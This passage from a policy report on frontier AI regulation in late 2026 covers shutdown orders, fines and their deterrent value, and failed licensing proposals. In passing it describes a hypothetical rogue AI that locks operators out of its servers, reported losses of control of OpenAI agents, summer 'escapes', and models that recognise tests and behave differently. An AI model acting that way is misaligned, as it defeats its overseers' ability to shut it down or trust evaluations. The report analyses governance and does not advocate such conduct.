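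A FRONTIER order would do little about weights that other people have already copied. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind an unrelated person in Brazil who downloaded the weights last year, and a thief would ignore it. Maldonado concludes that the best time to intervene with an open-weight model is before publication. The FRONTIER Act would allow that, but only if somebody found the danger while the weights were still private.

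A developer might also be unable to obey a shutdown order because the model has taken control of its own servers. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the Lieu bill, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords and locked its operators out. Someone at the data centre would then have to cut the power or the network connection. A switch that works through the same software as the model could fail when people need it. It would also be a target for attackers, who could use it to turn off a model that hospitals rely on.

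Officials can see whether a public chatbot has gone offline, but not whether engineers have stopped using a model internally. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem for very large developers. Their licensed verifiers could see records at any time, according to Rep. Trahan's office, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment. A smaller developer would have no such verifier, and the bill's emergency section gives officials no right to inspect its computers.

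## Fines and whether they deter

A developer that disobeys a shutdown order, hides an incident or withholds documents would usually face a fine. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine on a frontier developer under a law written for AI. Italy fined OpenAI under the GDPR, but a court annulled the decision.

### The largest fine under each law

| Law | Largest fine | Who imposes it | For what |
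|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, withholding information or model access, disobeying an order |
| GDPR | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | National privacy regulators | The most serious misuses of personal data |
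| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the state's Attorney General sues | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements about risk, breaking the company's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A court, if the state's Attorney General sues | Similar violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A court, if the state's Attorney General sues | Similar violations |
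| **Proposed:** FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | A court, if the US Attorney General or a participating state's sues | Breaking reporting, audit or verification duties |
| **Proposed:** FRONTIER Act | $10 million per violation per day | Federal authorities | Breaching an emergency order |
| **Proposed:** AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | Department of Homeland Security | Having no kill switch |
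| **Proposed:** AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | Department of Homeland Security | Disobeying a shutdown order |

Secondary sources disagree about the maximum European fine for refusing information. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, as consolidated in July 2026, has no such lower tier. A provider that withholds a document risks the same fine of up to 3% of turnover as one that breaks the main rules. The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

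The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but no sales could owe that much in Europe, although it would fall outside California's revenue test. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover, most of which comes from products other than AI models, would exceed €9 billion.

The American states set much lower maximum fines than their legislators first proposed. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out California's maximum of $1 million. It was $10 million before amendments, according to the California Assembly's analysis. New York made a similar cut from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains. Illinois adopted New York's reduced figures, according to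 the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### California's first lawsuit

California has had a case in which it might have used its new fine of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law. SB 53 has no daily rate, so a document six months late might count as a single violation.

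California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like an SB 53 violation.

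Bonta can seek more under the older laws. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading statement separately, and 100,000 violations would come to $250 million. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

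### What a fine costs in revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $185 million a day, so California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. Even the $30 million fine that New York's legislators first proposed would have equalled less than four hours of revenue.

Percentage fines are larger but depend on timing. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue from the preceding financial year, which helps a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of the year, a fine imposed in December 2026 could reach about $170 million, which is less than one day's current revenue. A few weeks later, the fine would be based on 2026 revenue instead. The growth rates in the filing imply about $33 billion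 for the first three quarters of 2026, so if the fourth matches the third, the year's total will be around $50 billion and the largest possible fine about $1.5 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 turnover | About $170 million | 22 hours |
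| EU AI Act, on 2026 turnover | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |
| GDPR, on 2026 turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million a day | 8 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, no switch | $2 million a day | 16 minutes of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10 million a day | 78 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown order | $20 million a day | 2.6 hours of each day |

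Revenue overstates the company's ability to pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, or about $6 million a day, so an extra $20 million a day would more than quadruple its losses. Fixed fines are also larger relative to the revenue of smaller developers. For a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue.

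### When breaking the rule pays

A company that thinks only about money will compare two amounts, its gain from breaking a rule and the penalty it should expect:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size can release a model four weeks early by skipping a required risk assessment, and the model raises the company's revenue by 5%. The early release brings in about $259 million. In California, the expected penalty for one violation can't exceed $1 million, even if the company is certain to be caught. In Europe, a 10% chance of the full $1.5 billion fine makes the expected penalty $150 million, so early release still looks worthwhile. The chance would have to exceed 17% for the expected penalty to be larger than the added revenue.

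The company would spend much of that $259 million on running the model. If only a tenth were profit, it would gain $26 million, and a 2% chance of the full European fine would be enough to deter it. The Californian fine would not deter it on either assumption, unless the Attorney General could prove dozens of violations.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. When the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, the fine was about 3% of its turnover, though competition law allowed up to 10%. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted and what the provider has promised to do. The Commission also prefers informal talks, which makes a fine less likely for a company that cooperates late.

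The chance of being caught is lowest for models that a company uses only in-house. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If a developer can miss a loss of control on its own servers, a regulator is unlikely to find it without help.

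Companies have reasons besides fines to obey. A public finding that a developer broke a safety law could drive away customers such as hospitals and banks, help victims sue, or frighten investors before a share sale. Those costs may well exceed $1 million, and they probably account for most of the state laws' deterrent effect.

### Harms too large and fines too late

Fines deter least where the possible damage is greatest, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But a developer worth $200 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $200 million, less than the $259 million it would gain by releasing four weeks early. Its shareholders would expect to profit from the release, while everyone else would bear most of the expected damage. Raising the maximum fine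 wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay it.

Most fines also come long after the conduct. The Commission found that Google had started favouring its shopping service in January 2008. It opened a formal case in 2010 and imposed the fine in 2017. Google provided bank guarantees while it appealed and paid only after losing its last appeal in September 2024, nearly 17 years after the conduct began. OpenAI published its first GPT model a year after the fine and released GPT-4 before Google paid.

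Companies can get a fine annulled on appeal. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for conduct between 2002 and 2007. Intel paid that year, but an EU court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission later imposed a much smaller fine for part of the same conduct.

Enforcement has been faster under newer laws. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after opening its case. But a developer can replace its models several times in two years.

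Delay also makes a fine cheaper. For a company that expects to earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $1.5 billion fine in seven years is equivalent to paying about $770 million today, before any interest the Commission adds.

The AI Act's procedure allows for similar delays. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and may ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to ten years in all. A fine for a breach that ended in October 2026 could therefore come as late as October 2036, plus any time spent in court. These extensions at least stop a company from escaping a fine by stalling. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

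### Penalties for disobeying an order or withholding information

A fine works better when it enforces another power. If the Secretary of Commerce orders a chatbot offline and it is still answering questions the next morning, the government can prove the breach without years of investigation. The company is almost certain to be caught, and the government does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million. At the AI Kill Switch Act's rate, it would owe $900 million for the same period.

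Even these sums might not deter a company from violating an order that covers its most profitable model. A model that earned half of Anthropic's revenue would bring in about $92 million a day, so on revenue alone the company could pay $20 million a day and still come out ahead. The FRONTIER Act would also make wilful violations of an emergency order a crime, according to Rep. Trahan's office, and an executive can't treat possible prosecution as a business expense. A daily fine should be a stronger deterrent when a model is still in training and earns nothing yet, although the developer may value the research that the model speeds up.

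The Commission has no daily rate of this kind for model providers. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", but neither sets an amount. A provider that ignored a withdrawal order would face a single fine of up to 3%, after the usual hearing.

Fines for withholding information can take effect earlier still. The Commission will know by its deadline whether it has received the documents it requested, and it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, which is the hardest thing to prove. The threat of a 3% fine may have helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to answer the Commission's formal requests in the autumn, though the companies also had a public inquiry to worry about.

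Bonta has weaker powers in California. He says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with his office. SB 53 lets Bonta seek a penalty for a missing report but not for an unhelpful answer to a follow-up question, so he would normally have to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. In the meantime, OpenAI can keep training and testing its models.

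## Proposals to license frontier models and why none became law

Outside China, a developer can normally release a model unless an authority acts to stop it. Licensing would reverse that default by making the developer wait for approval, even if officials had noticed no danger. Recall orders, export letters and fines work only if an official notices a danger and has a legal power that covers it.

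Suppose a regulator needs 60 days to study a model that its developer plans to launch in 14. If the regulator can only forbid the launch, the public will have had the model for 46 days by the time the study ends. If the developer needs a licence, it has to wait for the regulator's decision, so it has a reason to hand over its test results quickly. The European Commission, by contrast, must request documents and threaten a fine.

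If companies needed a licence only to deploy a model, they could still use a dangerous one in-house. To prevent that, a government would have to require a licence for training or internal use.

### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, favoured a safety review like the one for medicines. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

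That July, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write. They gave three reasons for acting before a model is released: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and models spread quickly once they are out. They wanted governments to set safety standards first, then require developers to register and report, and then choose a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement, though they warned that it could be too burdensome for the models of the day.

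Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework in September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that built advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The senators did not say what score a model would need to pass, and they never turned the framework into a licensing bill.

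### SB 1047 from first draft to veto

California's SB 1047 got much closer to becoming law, although it never required a licence. Scott Wiener's first draft, from February 2024, required a developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations to decide beforehand whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model, keep the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to certify compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

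The developer, not the state, would therefore have decided whether a model was safe enough. But the bill, unlike SB 53, would have prohibited the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the Attorney General could have gone to court to stop a release.

In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. The amendments also lowered the developer's duty from giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe to taking "reasonable care", and largely limited fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by about three to one.

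Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of setting, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the veto. SB 53 differs mainly in its requirements for developers, who must publish their safety plans and follow them.

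### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers above a compute threshold would have to join before releasing a model. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no minimum score, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that performed very badly in the tests.

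On 10 June 2026, the day after Anthropic released Fable 5, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that would require a qualified third party to test models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risks unacceptable based on the tests. Developers would have to wait for the tests before releasing a model, but could then release it unless the government blocked it.

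In July, Rasser proposed a statutory agency with 30 days to review each frontier model before release. The agency could respond in proportion to what it found, from requiring a patch for a narrow jailbreak to restricting access to a model with a dangerous capability and weak safeguards. The government would bear the burden of proof, and the agency's orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Rasser calls the review a mandatory gate, but developers could release a model if the agency took no action.

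In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would require advanced models to go through a secure testing environment before deployment (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). In September, he and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, proposed an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and get access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

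| Proposal | What the developer would need before going ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | A licence from a new agency | No licensing bill followed from the subcommittee |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | A licence from an independent body | The senators never introduced it as a bill |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Its own safety protocol, before training | Newsom vetoed it |
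| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | To take part in federal testing | Its sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later |
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | A third-party test, after which the government could block the release | Anthropic published a legislative proposal with it |
| Rasser's agency, July 2026 | A 30-day review | No bill |
| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, September 2026 | To give a federal board 45 days' access and meet its standards | A Republican senator blocked a request to pass it |

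Of these, only the two from 2023 clearly describe a licence. Some members of Congress want to go further than licensing. A September bill would permanently ban AI "superintelligence" and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of licensing often point out that governments already require approval before other dangerous products can be sold. In the United States, a drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before its first human trial of a drug, and can begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. The requirement for selling the drug is stricter, because the company must wait until the FDA approves it.

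Medicines mostly harm people one at a time, so a trial can show how often harm occurs. A model might do no damage for a year and then help one user cause a catastrophe, and a trial cannot measure how often such a rare event will happen. Drug development is also much slower than AI development. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, long enough for a developer to replace its best model many times.

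Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft, whose designs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify. Engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and testing an aircraft doesn't change how it performs, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Regulators also can't recall published weights the way they can ground an aircraft.

The FAA also shows how licensing can go wrong. It had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019.

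Nuclear plants are the closest parallel to a licence for training, because an American operator traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Unlike a reactor, though, a model can be copied and stolen within hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but AI companies have reason to fear that a slow regulator could halt their industry. Amodei thinks the most powerful models may eventually resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and may then need stricter rules than aircraft do.

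### The case against prior approval

A licence needs a standard, but no agreed test shows that a frontier model is safe. If testers make 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand such requests. A billion similar requests could still produce up to a million failures. Attackers also look for weak points that testers missed.

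Supporters can answer that a regulator doesn't need proof of safety. It could refuse a licence to a developer that hadn't secured its weights, or whose model had given testers instructions for attacking a hospital. Limiting the tests to four risks, as Amodei suggests, makes the regulator's job easier. A licence can protect against known dangers this way, but it would protect poorly against behaviour that testers haven't thought of. Officials would have to choose between approving models they didn't fully understand and blocking nearly everything.

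The shortage of skilled officials is easier to fix. According to Rasser, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year, or around 11 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hiring would take longer than finding the money, since developers pay well for the same people. Understaffing also does more damage under a licensing law, because each application awaiting review keeps a product off the market. Rasser's lapsing deadlines protect companies from these delays, but they let a model through when the agency is overwhelmed.

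Many critics suspect that the largest companies want licensing in order to keep out competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made this accusation in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would face it too. Any company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork, but a delay would be harder on a new developer, which may have nothing else to sell, than on an established one, which can live off its existing products. A regulator would also rely on the largest companies for much of the expertise behind its standards.

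Rasser replies that Washington already has a worse form of capture, since in June one company's report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another company's models. To protect the new agency, he would give its leaders fixed terms, make them wait before taking industry jobs, and fund it from taxes instead of company fees. These measures would protect better against industry influence than against a president who wanted to reward friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denying it to the Democrats. A licensing law without published criteria would make such favoritism easier.

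The argument about open models is the hardest to settle. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so requiring approval before release is more useful than any power used afterward. But researchers and small companies depend on published models, and no developer can promise how others will use a copy. During the SB 1047 debate, Meta and other opponents warned that the risk of liability would discourage companies from publishing models. An American licence also would not bind Chinese developers, which make the best open models. Although it could stop an American company from publishing a model that posed a new danger, it would not protect Americans from dangerous models that foreign companies had already published.

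Opponents also fear losing the race with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI as an economic and ideological contest. China requires approval before a chatbot's public launch, but President Trump wrote in September that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Rasser argues that a 30-day review would overlap with the tests that developers already run, and that sudden shutdowns like June's do more than a review would to push foreign customers towards Chinese models. This argument is persuasive for a review with a firm deadline, but an open-ended review could cause American developers to lose their lead.

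In the United States, a licensing law would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints, which are rules that require approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let states review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and went promptly to a judge. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that an export licensing scheme for encryption source code was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new ruling.

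A developer that wanted to publish its weights would rely on *Bernstein*. The government could reply that people don't read model weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. A licence requirement for a hosted service should be easier to defend than one for publishing weights, especially if officials judged the model's ability to attack computers and not its opinions. The *Freedman* safeguards would also protect developers from the favouritism that critics fear, so legislators have good reason to include them even if courts don't require them.

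### Why no legislature passed a licensing law

Companies disagreed about licensing from the first hearing, and most moved away from it as legislators began writing bills. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

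Lobbying clearly changed SB 1047, since several of the August amendments followed Anthropic's requests, but it did not stop the legislature from passing the bill. Opponents then had only Governor Newsom left to persuade, and Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. It is impossible to say how much lobbying influenced Newsom, who had his own reasons to protect an industry based largely in his state. In Washington, companies had little need to fight a licensing bill because the senators who proposed licensing in 2023 never wrote one.

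Lobbyists also resist duties much weaker than licensing. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The two representatives' July bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires only one audit a year.

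The change of administration in January 2025 made a licensing law much less likely, but it doesn't explain why earlier proposals failed. President Biden's 2023 order required reports but did not require approval. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a plan for AI legislation that called for $32 billion a year in research spending and did not propose licensing. President Trump revoked Biden's order. According to Rasser, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in May 2026 that the White House was studying a security review, which he compared to the FDA's approval of drugs. Trump's order that June, however, kept pre-release review voluntary.

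States adopted transparency laws in place of stronger proposals. After his veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report favoured disclosure and outside evaluation. SB 53 followed that approach. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version replaced that prohibition with duties modelled on California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, around published safety frameworks.

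Amodei explains that Anthropic supported this approach because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce evidence for better laws later. This was reasonable, but its weakness is that the evidence arrived at the same time as the dangers. The argument also suited companies that preferred publishing plans to waiting for permission.

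The EU requires an outside assessment before companies can sell some AI products, such as certain medical devices, but its legislators didn't extend this requirement to general-purpose models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They wanted to protect European developers, which were behind the American ones. The final Act kept binding duties but left enforcement to a supervisor that can intervene when it sees a problem. The decision not to require prior approval came before Trump's election and the American lobbying over SB 1047, so neither can have caused it.

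### How the events of 2026 moved positions

The escapes and break-ins of the summer changed more minds than three years of hearings had. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that warnings from a resigning Anthropic researcher had jolted lawmakers. Cruz was by then working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Their draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had changed direction again. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that the company was the most supportive of these talks.

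Advocacy groups and other senators asked for more. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September, organisations as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. In the *Washington Post*, Hawley argued for compulsory testing. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

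The people who could bring a bill to a vote or sign it changed their positions much less. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", Solender reports, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties.

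On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass his safety board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, while the groups behind the September letter insisted that states keep the right to go further. Senators who agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model still disagreed about who should decide and what would happen to the state laws.

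Schatz told Roll Call that Congress should take up the issue after the November election, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. By early December, Congress had passed neither a licensing requirement nor a power to block releases. Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws had meanwhile asked the leading companies to agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks that each company was complying (Sen. Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).
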